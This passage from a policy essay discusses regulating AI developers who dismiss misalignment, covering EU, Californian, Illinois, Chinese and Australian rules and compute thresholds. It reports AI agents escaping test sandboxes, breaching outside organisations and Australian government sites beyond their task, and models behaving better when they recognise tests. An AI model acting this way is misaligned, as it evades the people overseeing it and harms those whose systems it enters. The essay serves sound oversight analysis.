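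Commitment explained part of the difference between mills, while rules and public pressure produced most of the improvement across all of them. Fourteen mills is a small sample, and a manager whose mill is already clean may find it easier to sound committed. But the finding suggests that a regulator can get large improvements from a reluctant company if it can measure the results, as it can with pollution. Where it can't, as with misalignment, managers have more room to do a task well or badly, and I expect commitment to matter more than it did for the mills.

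Companies may also exceed the rules because they fear the regulator. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that credible enforcement led many plants already within the legal limit to cut their discharges further. A plant can't control its discharges perfectly, so a manager who expects fines will leave a margin for error. A developer who expected a serious penalty for an under-tested model might likewise test for longer than the rules require, without changing his mind about the danger.

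### How Volkswagen passed the test

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company passing a safety or pollution test without having the quality the test was meant to measure. American regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

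The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, wanted to show that diesel cars could meet strict American emissions limits in everyday use, so it paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure three of them with portable equipment. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The same two Volkswagens passed when tested in a Californian government laboratory.

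After the researchers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen told officials that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and recalled almost 500,000 cars for a software update. California tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. It had installed the cheating software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

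The road tests worked because they measured the pollution itself, in ordinary conditions, using equipment and cars that Volkswagen didn't control. Regulators' refusal to approve new models mattered too, since the company had spent more than a year explaining away the evidence. From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass a test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

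An AI model can produce the same pattern without anyone cheating. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, whereas models often recognise tests because of what they learned in training, and may behave better during them. A developer who dismisses misalignment could therefore submit an honest report on a model that behaves well only when tested. Nobody at the company would know of any deception, so an investigation would find no guilty engineer or incriminating email.

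### What a signature on Europe's Code tells us

Whether a developer signs the EU Code of Practice reveals little about its views on misalignment. On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company wouldn't sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His objections were legal, and he gave no opinion on misalignment in the statement. Meta's safety framework, published that February, covered cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. SB 53 has required large developers to cover that risk since January 2026, whatever they think of the European Code.

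xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the part that deals with loss of control. In its announcement on 31 July 2025, it said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". The next month it published its final safety framework, along with the model card that Grok 4 had lacked at its release.

xAI's framework has a measurable limit for loss of control. The company will accept a model for release if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict, under pressure, what they otherwise state as true. Grok 4's model card reported a result within the limit. But a model could lie in 49% of cases and pass, and one that never lied could still resist being switched off. The limit could be an honest first step in a field with few good tests, though a company doing the least that the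 text allowed might well have chosen the same one.

The Code calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the European Commission could object that one public test isn't enough. It could also ask Meta what it does instead. Signing affects which arguments each company can use, but the Commission would have to look at the testing itself to learn how seriously either company takes the risk.

### The first complaint under California's law

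The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned OpenAI, whose leaders say they worry about losing control of AI. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classed it as its first model to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI seemed to have released the model without these safeguards, and had therefore broken the law.

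OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without help. It had concluded from indirect tests and the opinions of its own experts that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It has also said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

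The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February.

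OpenAI's interpretation may be correct. But the company wrote the promise, decided what it meant and judged whether the model had the ability that would trigger it, using tests that it describes as stand-ins for better ones. OpenAI may have done all this sincerely, but a dismissive developer would have the same freedom and less reason to resolve doubts in favour of caution. If the Attorney General publicly decided the matter either way, other developers would know whether they can rely on vague wording in their own frameworks. If Shimshack and Ward's findings carry over to AI, a penalty might also lead other companies to comply by a wider margin.

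### Does belief produce good practice?

The incidents of 2026 cast some doubt on the assumption so far that a developer worried about misalignment would do better. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from outside systems, but its precautions failed. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage in August, the attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

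Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company had misconfigured the evaluations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot despite the company's controls on its internet access. OpenAI had already paused some training in August to improve security.

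Both companies' leaders had said publicly that losing control of AI was a serious danger, and Anthropic had the highest-scoring safety framework in SaferAI's study. Despite these beliefs, the companies didn't build reliable barriers around the tests or notice quickly when the barriers failed. Containing an agent is an engineering job, and a company can care a great deal about it and still do it badly. LeCun's complaint about badly designed sandboxes is fair but incomplete.

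The companies with the most incidents on record may have run the most tests and admitted the most failures, so their records don't show that worried companies are more dangerous. A developer that never tests its agents' hacking abilities can't have an accident during such a test, and one that doesn't check its old logs won't discover past accidents.

Belief seems to have made more difference to what the companies did next. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. A chief executive who dismissed misalignment could have called that an ordinary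 fault in following instructions and released the model with tighter permissions.

But both companies were also under investigation by then, and any company in their position might have slowed down. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, although he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. So a company can evidently delay a model without sharing Amodei's fears.

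### Where half-hearted compliance does most damage

Of the four decisions, the choice of which risks to test for is the least affected by disbelief, because a regulator can read the list and see whether it includes loss of control. The decision to release is also easy to observe, although a company can keep quiet about models it uses internally. Disbelief does the most damage to how hard the company tests and how it interprets the results. In a report, twenty days of half-hearted testing look much like twenty days of good testing, and a company that explains away a warning may sincerely believe its explanation.

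A company would have less freedom to explain away test results if it had to write down beforehand which ones would count as evidence of misalignment and what it would then do. If the dismissive chief executive had agreed in advance that any unauthorised use of an outside machine would trigger retraining, he couldn't later call the escape a sandbox fault and carry on. He would try to choose results he never expected to see, so a regulator or outside evaluator would have to approve the list. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project might have ended sooner if somebody outside the company had decided before the release what the rule meant.

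Surprise checks make it harder to behave well only for the inspector. American environmental officials can visit chemical plants unannounced to see whether they follow their own safety plans. Coglianese and Lazer note that occasional visits are enough to check expensive equipment, such as a refrigeration system, because a company that has installed it is unlikely to remove it. Checking habits, such as cleaning a work surface, may take almost constant observation. Sandboxes and monitoring systems are more like the refrigeration system, but staff can change their settings in minutes. An inspector who arrived unannounced before a risky test might have caught the kind of configuration error that Anthropic made.

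A regulator could check the quality of a developer's testing without watching its staff every day. It could wait until the model was finished and then choose the tests itself, so the developer couldn't train the model in advance to pass them. The model might still recognise that it was being tested, so the tests would have to closely resemble ordinary work.

Outcome tests go further by measuring behavior in ordinary use, as the road tests did with the Volkswagens. An evaluator could randomly sample jobs an agent did for consenting customers and count how often it exceeded its permissions or falsely reported what it had done. The developer's opinion of misalignment wouldn't affect the count. But a diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, whereas a model might behave well on a million jobs and badly on the first one that gave it a real opportunity. Sampling could therefore easily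 miss the rare, serious fault that people fear most, although it would catch frequent small ones.

Whistleblowers can reveal problems that inspections miss. SB 53 protects safety staff who report that their company has broken the law, as well as those who warn of a serious danger. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them monthly on the company's response. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

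These protections work best against deception, since somebody has to delete the log or invent the test result, and colleagues may notice. They do less about minimal compliance, because an employee can't report an escape that nobody looked for. Specific rules make minimal compliance easier to report. An engineer who thinks the testing was a sham can report a violation if the rule requires 20 days of tests and the developer spent three, but she can report only her opinion if the rule requires "appropriate" testing.

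## Which developers do the rules not reach?

The rules do not reach developers whose models or revenues are too small, who work in another country, or who have left the regulated market. They may also not cover developers who keep their models in-house, build on weights that somebody else published, or work for a government. Because of the unilateralist's curse, even one such developer matters if its system is dangerous enough.

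### Too small for the law

In June 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Yet Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, about a fifth of the threshold for the heavier duties in California and New York. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will pass $500 million in 2028, and the heavier duties could apply from 2029. Investors already valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026.

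A new American company with billions from investors and no sales would escape in the same way. If it trained a model above $10^{26}$ operations, California would still make it report serious incidents and forbid it to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but wouldn't require it to write a safety framework.

Europe has no revenue threshold, but some very capable models fall below its compute threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. It scored 148 on the group's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147 and took about 86 times as much compute. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and one pair of models can't establish a trend, but the comparison shows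 how poorly compute can predict ability. Once someone notices a capable model below the threshold, the European Commission can designate it for the heavier duties.

Smaller developers remain subject to whatever their customers demand and to negligence law, although they are more likely to be judgment-proof.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the time it takes to fall from $C_0$ to $C_1$ is

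$$t = \frac{\log(C_0/C_1)}{\log r}$$

Suppose a capability needs $10^{26}$ operations today and that requirement falls by a factor of $r = 3$ each year. It will need $10^{25}$ after $\log 10 / \log 3$, or about 2.1 years. A developer could then build it with a tenth of the compute that triggers California's law, and could soon fall below Europe's threshold as well.

Nobody knows $r$ precisely. Bengio and colleagues put it between 2 and 6. Barnett (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a rough check based on newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but there were few models to compare.

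| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time to fall from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end for Bengio and colleagues | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | Low end for Barnett | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | High end for Bengio and colleagues | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 year |
| 60 times | High end for Barnett | 7 months |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A tenfold fall takes 3.3 halvings, so even under this one estimate it could take anywhere from 15 months to four years.

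Small developers may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method that save more compute the larger the training run. If this is right, a compute threshold would stay effective for longer against developers with little compute.

A fixed threshold still covers most developers at the frontier, because they use the compute they save to train bigger models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute behind the largest models grows about five times a year. If today's largest run used $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, next year's would use $2.5 \times 10^{27}$, further above the $10^{26}$ threshold. A developer that always stayed just below the threshold would fall further behind the leaders every year. But with $r$ at 3, in two years it could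 build a model that would take $9 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train today. If that is enough for a model to escape its developer's control, the risk remains even though the leaders have more powerful models.

The threshold can occasionally miss a leading model too. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above Europe's threshold but below California's. Developers can also improve a model without much more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model can gain frontier abilities by computing for longer as it works, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

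### Free to download within months

These calculations suggest that a frontier capability could take a year or two to fall below the thresholds. People whom no regulator supervises get it sooner, because companies publish the weights of models that are only a few months behind the frontier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measurements of the gap between open-weight and frontier models. Government testers have published others, including *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute. The most recent is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores.

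| Source | Date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
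| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The gap may be larger than some of these figures. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks may understate it by almost a factor of two. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate that Chinese models could soon trail by nine months, partly because their developers are finding it harder to rent advanced chips and distil American models.

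A regulator that learns of a dangerous ability at the frontier therefore has perhaps three to nine months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. The worried chief executive's three-month delay could use up much of that time. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois might not begin until the ability had spread. AISI points out that the release is permanent, because nobody can recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

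Governments can at least use tests of frontier models to predict what open models will soon be able to do. The tests can't show whether those open models will be misaligned, because that depends on how each developer trains its model. Most of the tests measure general ability or hacking, and none measures whether a model would evade control if it could.

Open weights also have benefits. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Outside researchers can also examine an open model without asking its developer for access.

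A developer that publishes a model's weights may have legal duties before it does so, but those duties rarely pass to the people who modify the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier counts as a new provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually takes less than 1%. A modifier who causes harm can still be liable for negligence if the victims can find the modifier and prove the connection.

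### Leaving the market, staying in-house and working for the state

A developer that finds a law too demanding can stop selling where it applies. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the European Union in 2024 because it considered the regulations there too unpredictable. A developer that leaves Europe must still follow the law wherever else it operates, and insurers and customers there can set their own conditions. But Europeans would still be at risk if one of its AI agents escaped and spread across the internet.

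California's and New York's rules on models used only internally apply just to large developers, and Europe's rules mostly cover models that a company puts on the market. A small company that kept its most powerful agent in-house would therefore face few legal constraints besides negligence law.

Government projects have the widest exemptions. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and an American state can't easily regulate the Pentagon. A private contractor may still have duties for the models it sells elsewhere. Safety practices within the government project itself depend largely on whether the government requires testing in its contracts and lets its own inspectors see the results.

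### China tests models without asking what developers think

China's rules instead cover companies that offer generative AI to the public, with no compute or revenue threshold. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file with the authorities. Under *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an earlier technical document, providers are to submit a safety assessment when they file.

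A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out how to do the assessment. The standard is formally "recommended", but officials can use it when they review compulsory filings. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and must update it every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of these risks. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

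Eight of the 31 types concern political or otherwise prohibited content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern the rights of others, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services with high safety requirements, such as medical advice.

The 31 types on the list include no test for loss of control or any other long-term risk, although the earlier technical document told providers to pay close attention to such risks. The questions test the content a model produces, so an agent that had escaped its sandbox could still pass. The standard also requires providers to check their models for backdoors (hidden ways to manipulate them) and to separate training systems from those serving the public. These precautions might help contain a misaligned model, but they don't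 show whether a model is misaligned.

The dismissive chief executive would have to run these tests if he launched a chatbot in Shanghai, whatever he thought of them. So must DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, as did Alibaba's cloud company. The standard's English translators doubt that China can enforce its stricter parts on companies competing so fiercely. Still, the standard shows that a government can impose a test on a whole industry without first persuading anyone that the risk is real. Adding tests for loss of control would be harder, because officials can recognise a forbidden answer much more easily than a hidden tendency to escape.

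### Can governments extend their reach?

Governments could regulate the companies that supply compute, for example by requiring cloud providers to identify customers who rent enough chips for a large training run and refuse those who haven't registered with a regulator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so this condition could reach a developer that ignores foreign laws. Supply restrictions already seem to have some effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai delayed releases after American officials tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

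The main objection is that suppliers would have to watch smaller and smaller customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency roughly triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. Developers can also look for other suppliers, as DeepSeek is doing by moving to Huawei's chips. A cloud company can tell how much compute a customer uses, but not whether the customer tests its models well.

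A large economy could also put pressure on developers abroad by forbidding its businesses to use a model unless the developer had passed certain tests. The dismissive chief executive would pay for a $500 million testing programme if it gave him access to $2 billion of profit in Europe. If he expected only $300 million, he would leave the European market, and businesses there would lose a useful product. A ban on sales also does little about weights that people can download for free.

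Governments could replace compute thresholds with thresholds based on what a model can do. A threshold that covered Grok 4 would then also cover Kimi K2.5, despite the difference in compute. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies, and a developer that dismisses misalignment may not have done so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also objects that tests can't cover every possible danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any threshold is a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure.

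A regulator could get around this by using scores from independent testers and investigating any model that came close to the frontier. That would work for models already on sale or available to download, but not for those a company kept secret. The Commission can also change Europe's compute threshold without a new law. But if it cut the threshold to a third every year to keep up with efficiency gains, after ten years it would be about 59,000 times lower and would cover many developers with harmless models.

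An international agreement could cover developers who move abroad and governments' own projects. Under Barnett's plan, states would ban training above a set amount of compute, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more powerful AI, and his plan aims to prevent dangerous training rather than improve safety tests. He argues that governments would need much the same monitoring even if they only wanted developers to use particular safety techniques.

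The plan's main weakness is that rival states would have to let each other check compliance. A government may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to its military data centres or classified research programmes, and smuggled chips may leave no records for inspectors to follow. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that a state had deleted a dangerous model, because a copy would be easy to hide. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

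## Who still has to be persuaded?

Every measure described so far replaces the need to persuade developers with a need to persuade someone else. A bank has to write the clause into its contract, a legislature has to pass the duty into law, and a court or an insurer has to take the danger seriously enough to make the developer pay for it.

A legal requirement can make persuasion much easier. Suppose five developers matter, and campaigners have an independent 80% chance of convincing each one. The chance of convincing all five is $0.8^5$, or 33%, and one unconvinced developer may be enough to cause a disaster, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A legislature can bind all five once a majority agrees, which in the Illinois House means 60 of 118 members. Legislators also earn nothing from a model's release, so they have less reason to dismiss the danger. But they know much less about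 AI than developers do, and they also have to consider lobbyists and elections.

### What each group has to believe

| Who decides | What they must accept | Does that include misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | AI is dangerous enough to justify some cost | No |
| Legislators | Developers won't deal with some serious danger unprompted | Not to pass a law, but somebody must care enough to keep misalignment in it |
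| Regulators applying a vague duty | A developer's tests or risk limits are too weak | Yes, if the tests are for loss of control |
| Judges enforcing a specific duty | The developer skipped what the law required | No |
| Judges and juries in a negligence case | A reasonable developer would have foreseen and prevented the harm | Yes, if a misaligned model caused it |
| Insurers | A claim is likely enough to affect the premium | Yes, unless the law fixes the precautions |

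A judge doesn't need an opinion about rogue agents to decide whether a company tested for 20 days. But whoever chose the 20 days and what the tests should look for did need one. If the law requires only "appropriate" testing, the regulator has to form that opinion in every case. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, a judge would also have to form one before halting a model.

### A governor who accepted the danger and vetoed the bill

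California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's Attorney General and to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Attorney General could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, defended it by pointing to human attackers, telling KQED that people were already trying to do things like shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier.

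Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for something risky. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

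A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, covers only models above a very high compute threshold. His decisive objection to SB 1047 was therefore probably not the size of the models it covered. SB 53 demanded much less of developers, and it followed an expert report that he had commissioned after the veto. In November 2026, after a summer of incidents, he recommended that the state itself be able to order an emergency shutdown, which goes further than the bill he had vetoed. He had believed all along that the danger was serious, but he seems to have changed his mind about how much interference with developers it justified.

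### Why nobody in the Illinois House voted no

In May 2026 the Illinois Senate approved the state's audit law 52–5, and the House passed it 110–0 the following week. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports testimony from Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. He said three leading developers had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

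The sponsors spoke about catastrophe in general terms. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, called the bill protection against "the most catastrophic risks" (Schweikert, *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*, 2026). Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, compared AI to the Wild West and said legislators shouldn't repeat the hands-off approach they had taken to social media. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, he spoke of "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

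None of these statements mentions a model acting against its makers' intentions. Levi and colleagues explain that the law still covers models that evade their developer's control, because Illinois used the same definition of catastrophic risk as California. So legislators who were thinking mainly of biological weapons voted for a duty that includes loss of control.

Opponents mostly objected to the bill's cost and vagueness. A coalition of start-ups said small companies would spend scarce money on lawyers. TechNet, a group of technology executives, said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then set out who could be an auditor, protected confidential information, postponed the main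 duties to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Curran became one of the bill's chief co-sponsors on the day of the House vote, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The bill was also easy to support. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, and its $500 million revenue threshold left out nearly every other company. Jon Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, called many of its requirements modest and worried that they might become the long-term norm. The vote is therefore poor evidence of how many members would have supported a power to hold back a model.

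Wisor's testimony is also a reason to care what at least some developers believe. His evidence about biological weapons came from companies that had tested for the danger and published the results. If every developer had skipped those tests, he would have had much less evidence to give the Senate.

### Opposition that isn't about misalignment

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, mostly without arguing about whether AI is dangerous. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. At the signing, he said that either the United States or China would win the AI race, and that companies couldn't be expected to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026)). According to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task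 Force*, the order is based on the premise that differing state laws impede innovation more than a single, light national standard would.

In a one-page memo to Utah in February 2026, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, assess risks and report incidents. It called the bill "unfixable" but gave no legal reasons, Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) reports. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, had said in December that he supported a national framework, but that it should come from Congress, and that until then states should be free to protect their people.

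The order doesn't override any state law by itself. It relies on lawsuits and the threat of withholding about $21 billion in federal broadband money (Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026)). In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but that case concerned a law on algorithmic discrimination rather than frontier safety (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). Illinois went ahead in July despite the opposition.

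Even if these officials accepted that misalignment is a real danger, they would still have to be persuaded that safety duties won't make America lose its lead over China, or that states are the right bodies to impose them. People who fear misalignment can reasonably disagree about the role of states, and Anthropic's own draft bill would override some state laws.

### Australia changes its mind

In 2024 an Australian Senate committee recommended an AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk (TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*). In December 2025 the government instead published a national plan that relied on existing laws and dropped its earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

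In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to collect public health data got into three Australian government websites. It also reached private files containing general data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law and that OpenAI didn't detect the breach until August. The company told the government in September by emailing a generic inbox that is checked once a day (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026)).

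On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan, which would require frontier companies to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties".

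The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable". He said its direct effects were minor, but that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). He added that Australia needed public acceptance of AI to enjoy its benefits. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, spoke about people who want to harm Australia and have the latest technology (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). He said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

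The government's review of the incident suggested a new crime, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. If Parliament adopts negligence law's standard of reasonableness, a developer's disbelief in misalignment would be no defence.

The ministers presented their response as protection against AI-driven cyber incidents, so they didn't have to decide whether the model or its containment was to blame. The review recommends considering compulsory reports of "misaligned behaviour", but the plan doesn't define "serious risk" or specify what evaluators must look for. A parliamentary committee has since recommended that evaluators work inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). If the final law defines serious risks as cyberattacks and biological weapons, those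 evaluators may never have to test whether a model exceeds its instructions during an ordinary task, as the OpenAI agent did.

A breach with minor effects achieved what the 2024 inquiry had not, without anyone first having to win an argument about human extinction. The late notice probably mattered as much as the breach, and other companies' incidents had already made governments uneasy.

### Winning support on other grounds

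People who worry about misalignment can therefore look for allies who worry about something else, such as cyberattacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), issued with partner agencies, warned in June that AI was rapidly increasing the scale and speed of cyber threats. Agencies can believe this without believing that a model would ever attack anyone of its own accord. People who worry about biological weapons or AI-assisted fraud could be allies for the same reason.

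The allies run into difficulty when they settle the details. Imagine a legislature of 100 members in which 60 fear cyberattacks and 20 fear loss of control. Ten of those 20 fear both, so 70 members fear at least one. A bill covering both dangers would pass easily. Then somebody proposes removing the ten weeks of tests for loss of control to save companies money. The 80 members who don't fear loss of control have no strong reason of their own to object, and they can pass the bill without the other 20. The bill may still mention loss of control in a definition, since that costs companies nothing, but it would no longer require the tests.

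Tests for other dangers won't necessarily detect misalignment. An evaluator testing for cyberattacks might ask the model to break into a practice network and measure how far it gets, while one testing for misalignment gives it ordinary work and checks whether it breaks into something nobody mentioned. The dismissive chief executive could run the first kind of test for ten weeks, install filters to block hacking requests, and never find the log of his agent's escape. A model could also pass tests of whether its answers would help someone carry out a biological attack, and whether criminals could use it to impersonate a bank's customers, but still evade its developer's control.

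Precautions against hackers and misaligned agents overlap more than the tests for them do. Secure sandboxes, complete logs, protected weights and incident reports help against both. Good evaluators can also look for both dangers at once, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it recorded attacks by GPT-6 Astra that nobody had requested. A law can require separate tests for each danger, as Europe's Code does.

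Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are a good test of how wide the coalition could be. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Yet they support incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection, which would produce better evidence whoever turns out to be right about misalignment. They oppose restricting who can build powerful models, because they think this would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

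Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with several of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Both groups agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that transparency, auditing and reporting are useful. So people who doubt that misalignment will cause a catastrophe may still help pass laws that reveal more about it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably leave the coalition if it tried to license developers or cap the size of training runs.

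### Companies accept tests before restraint

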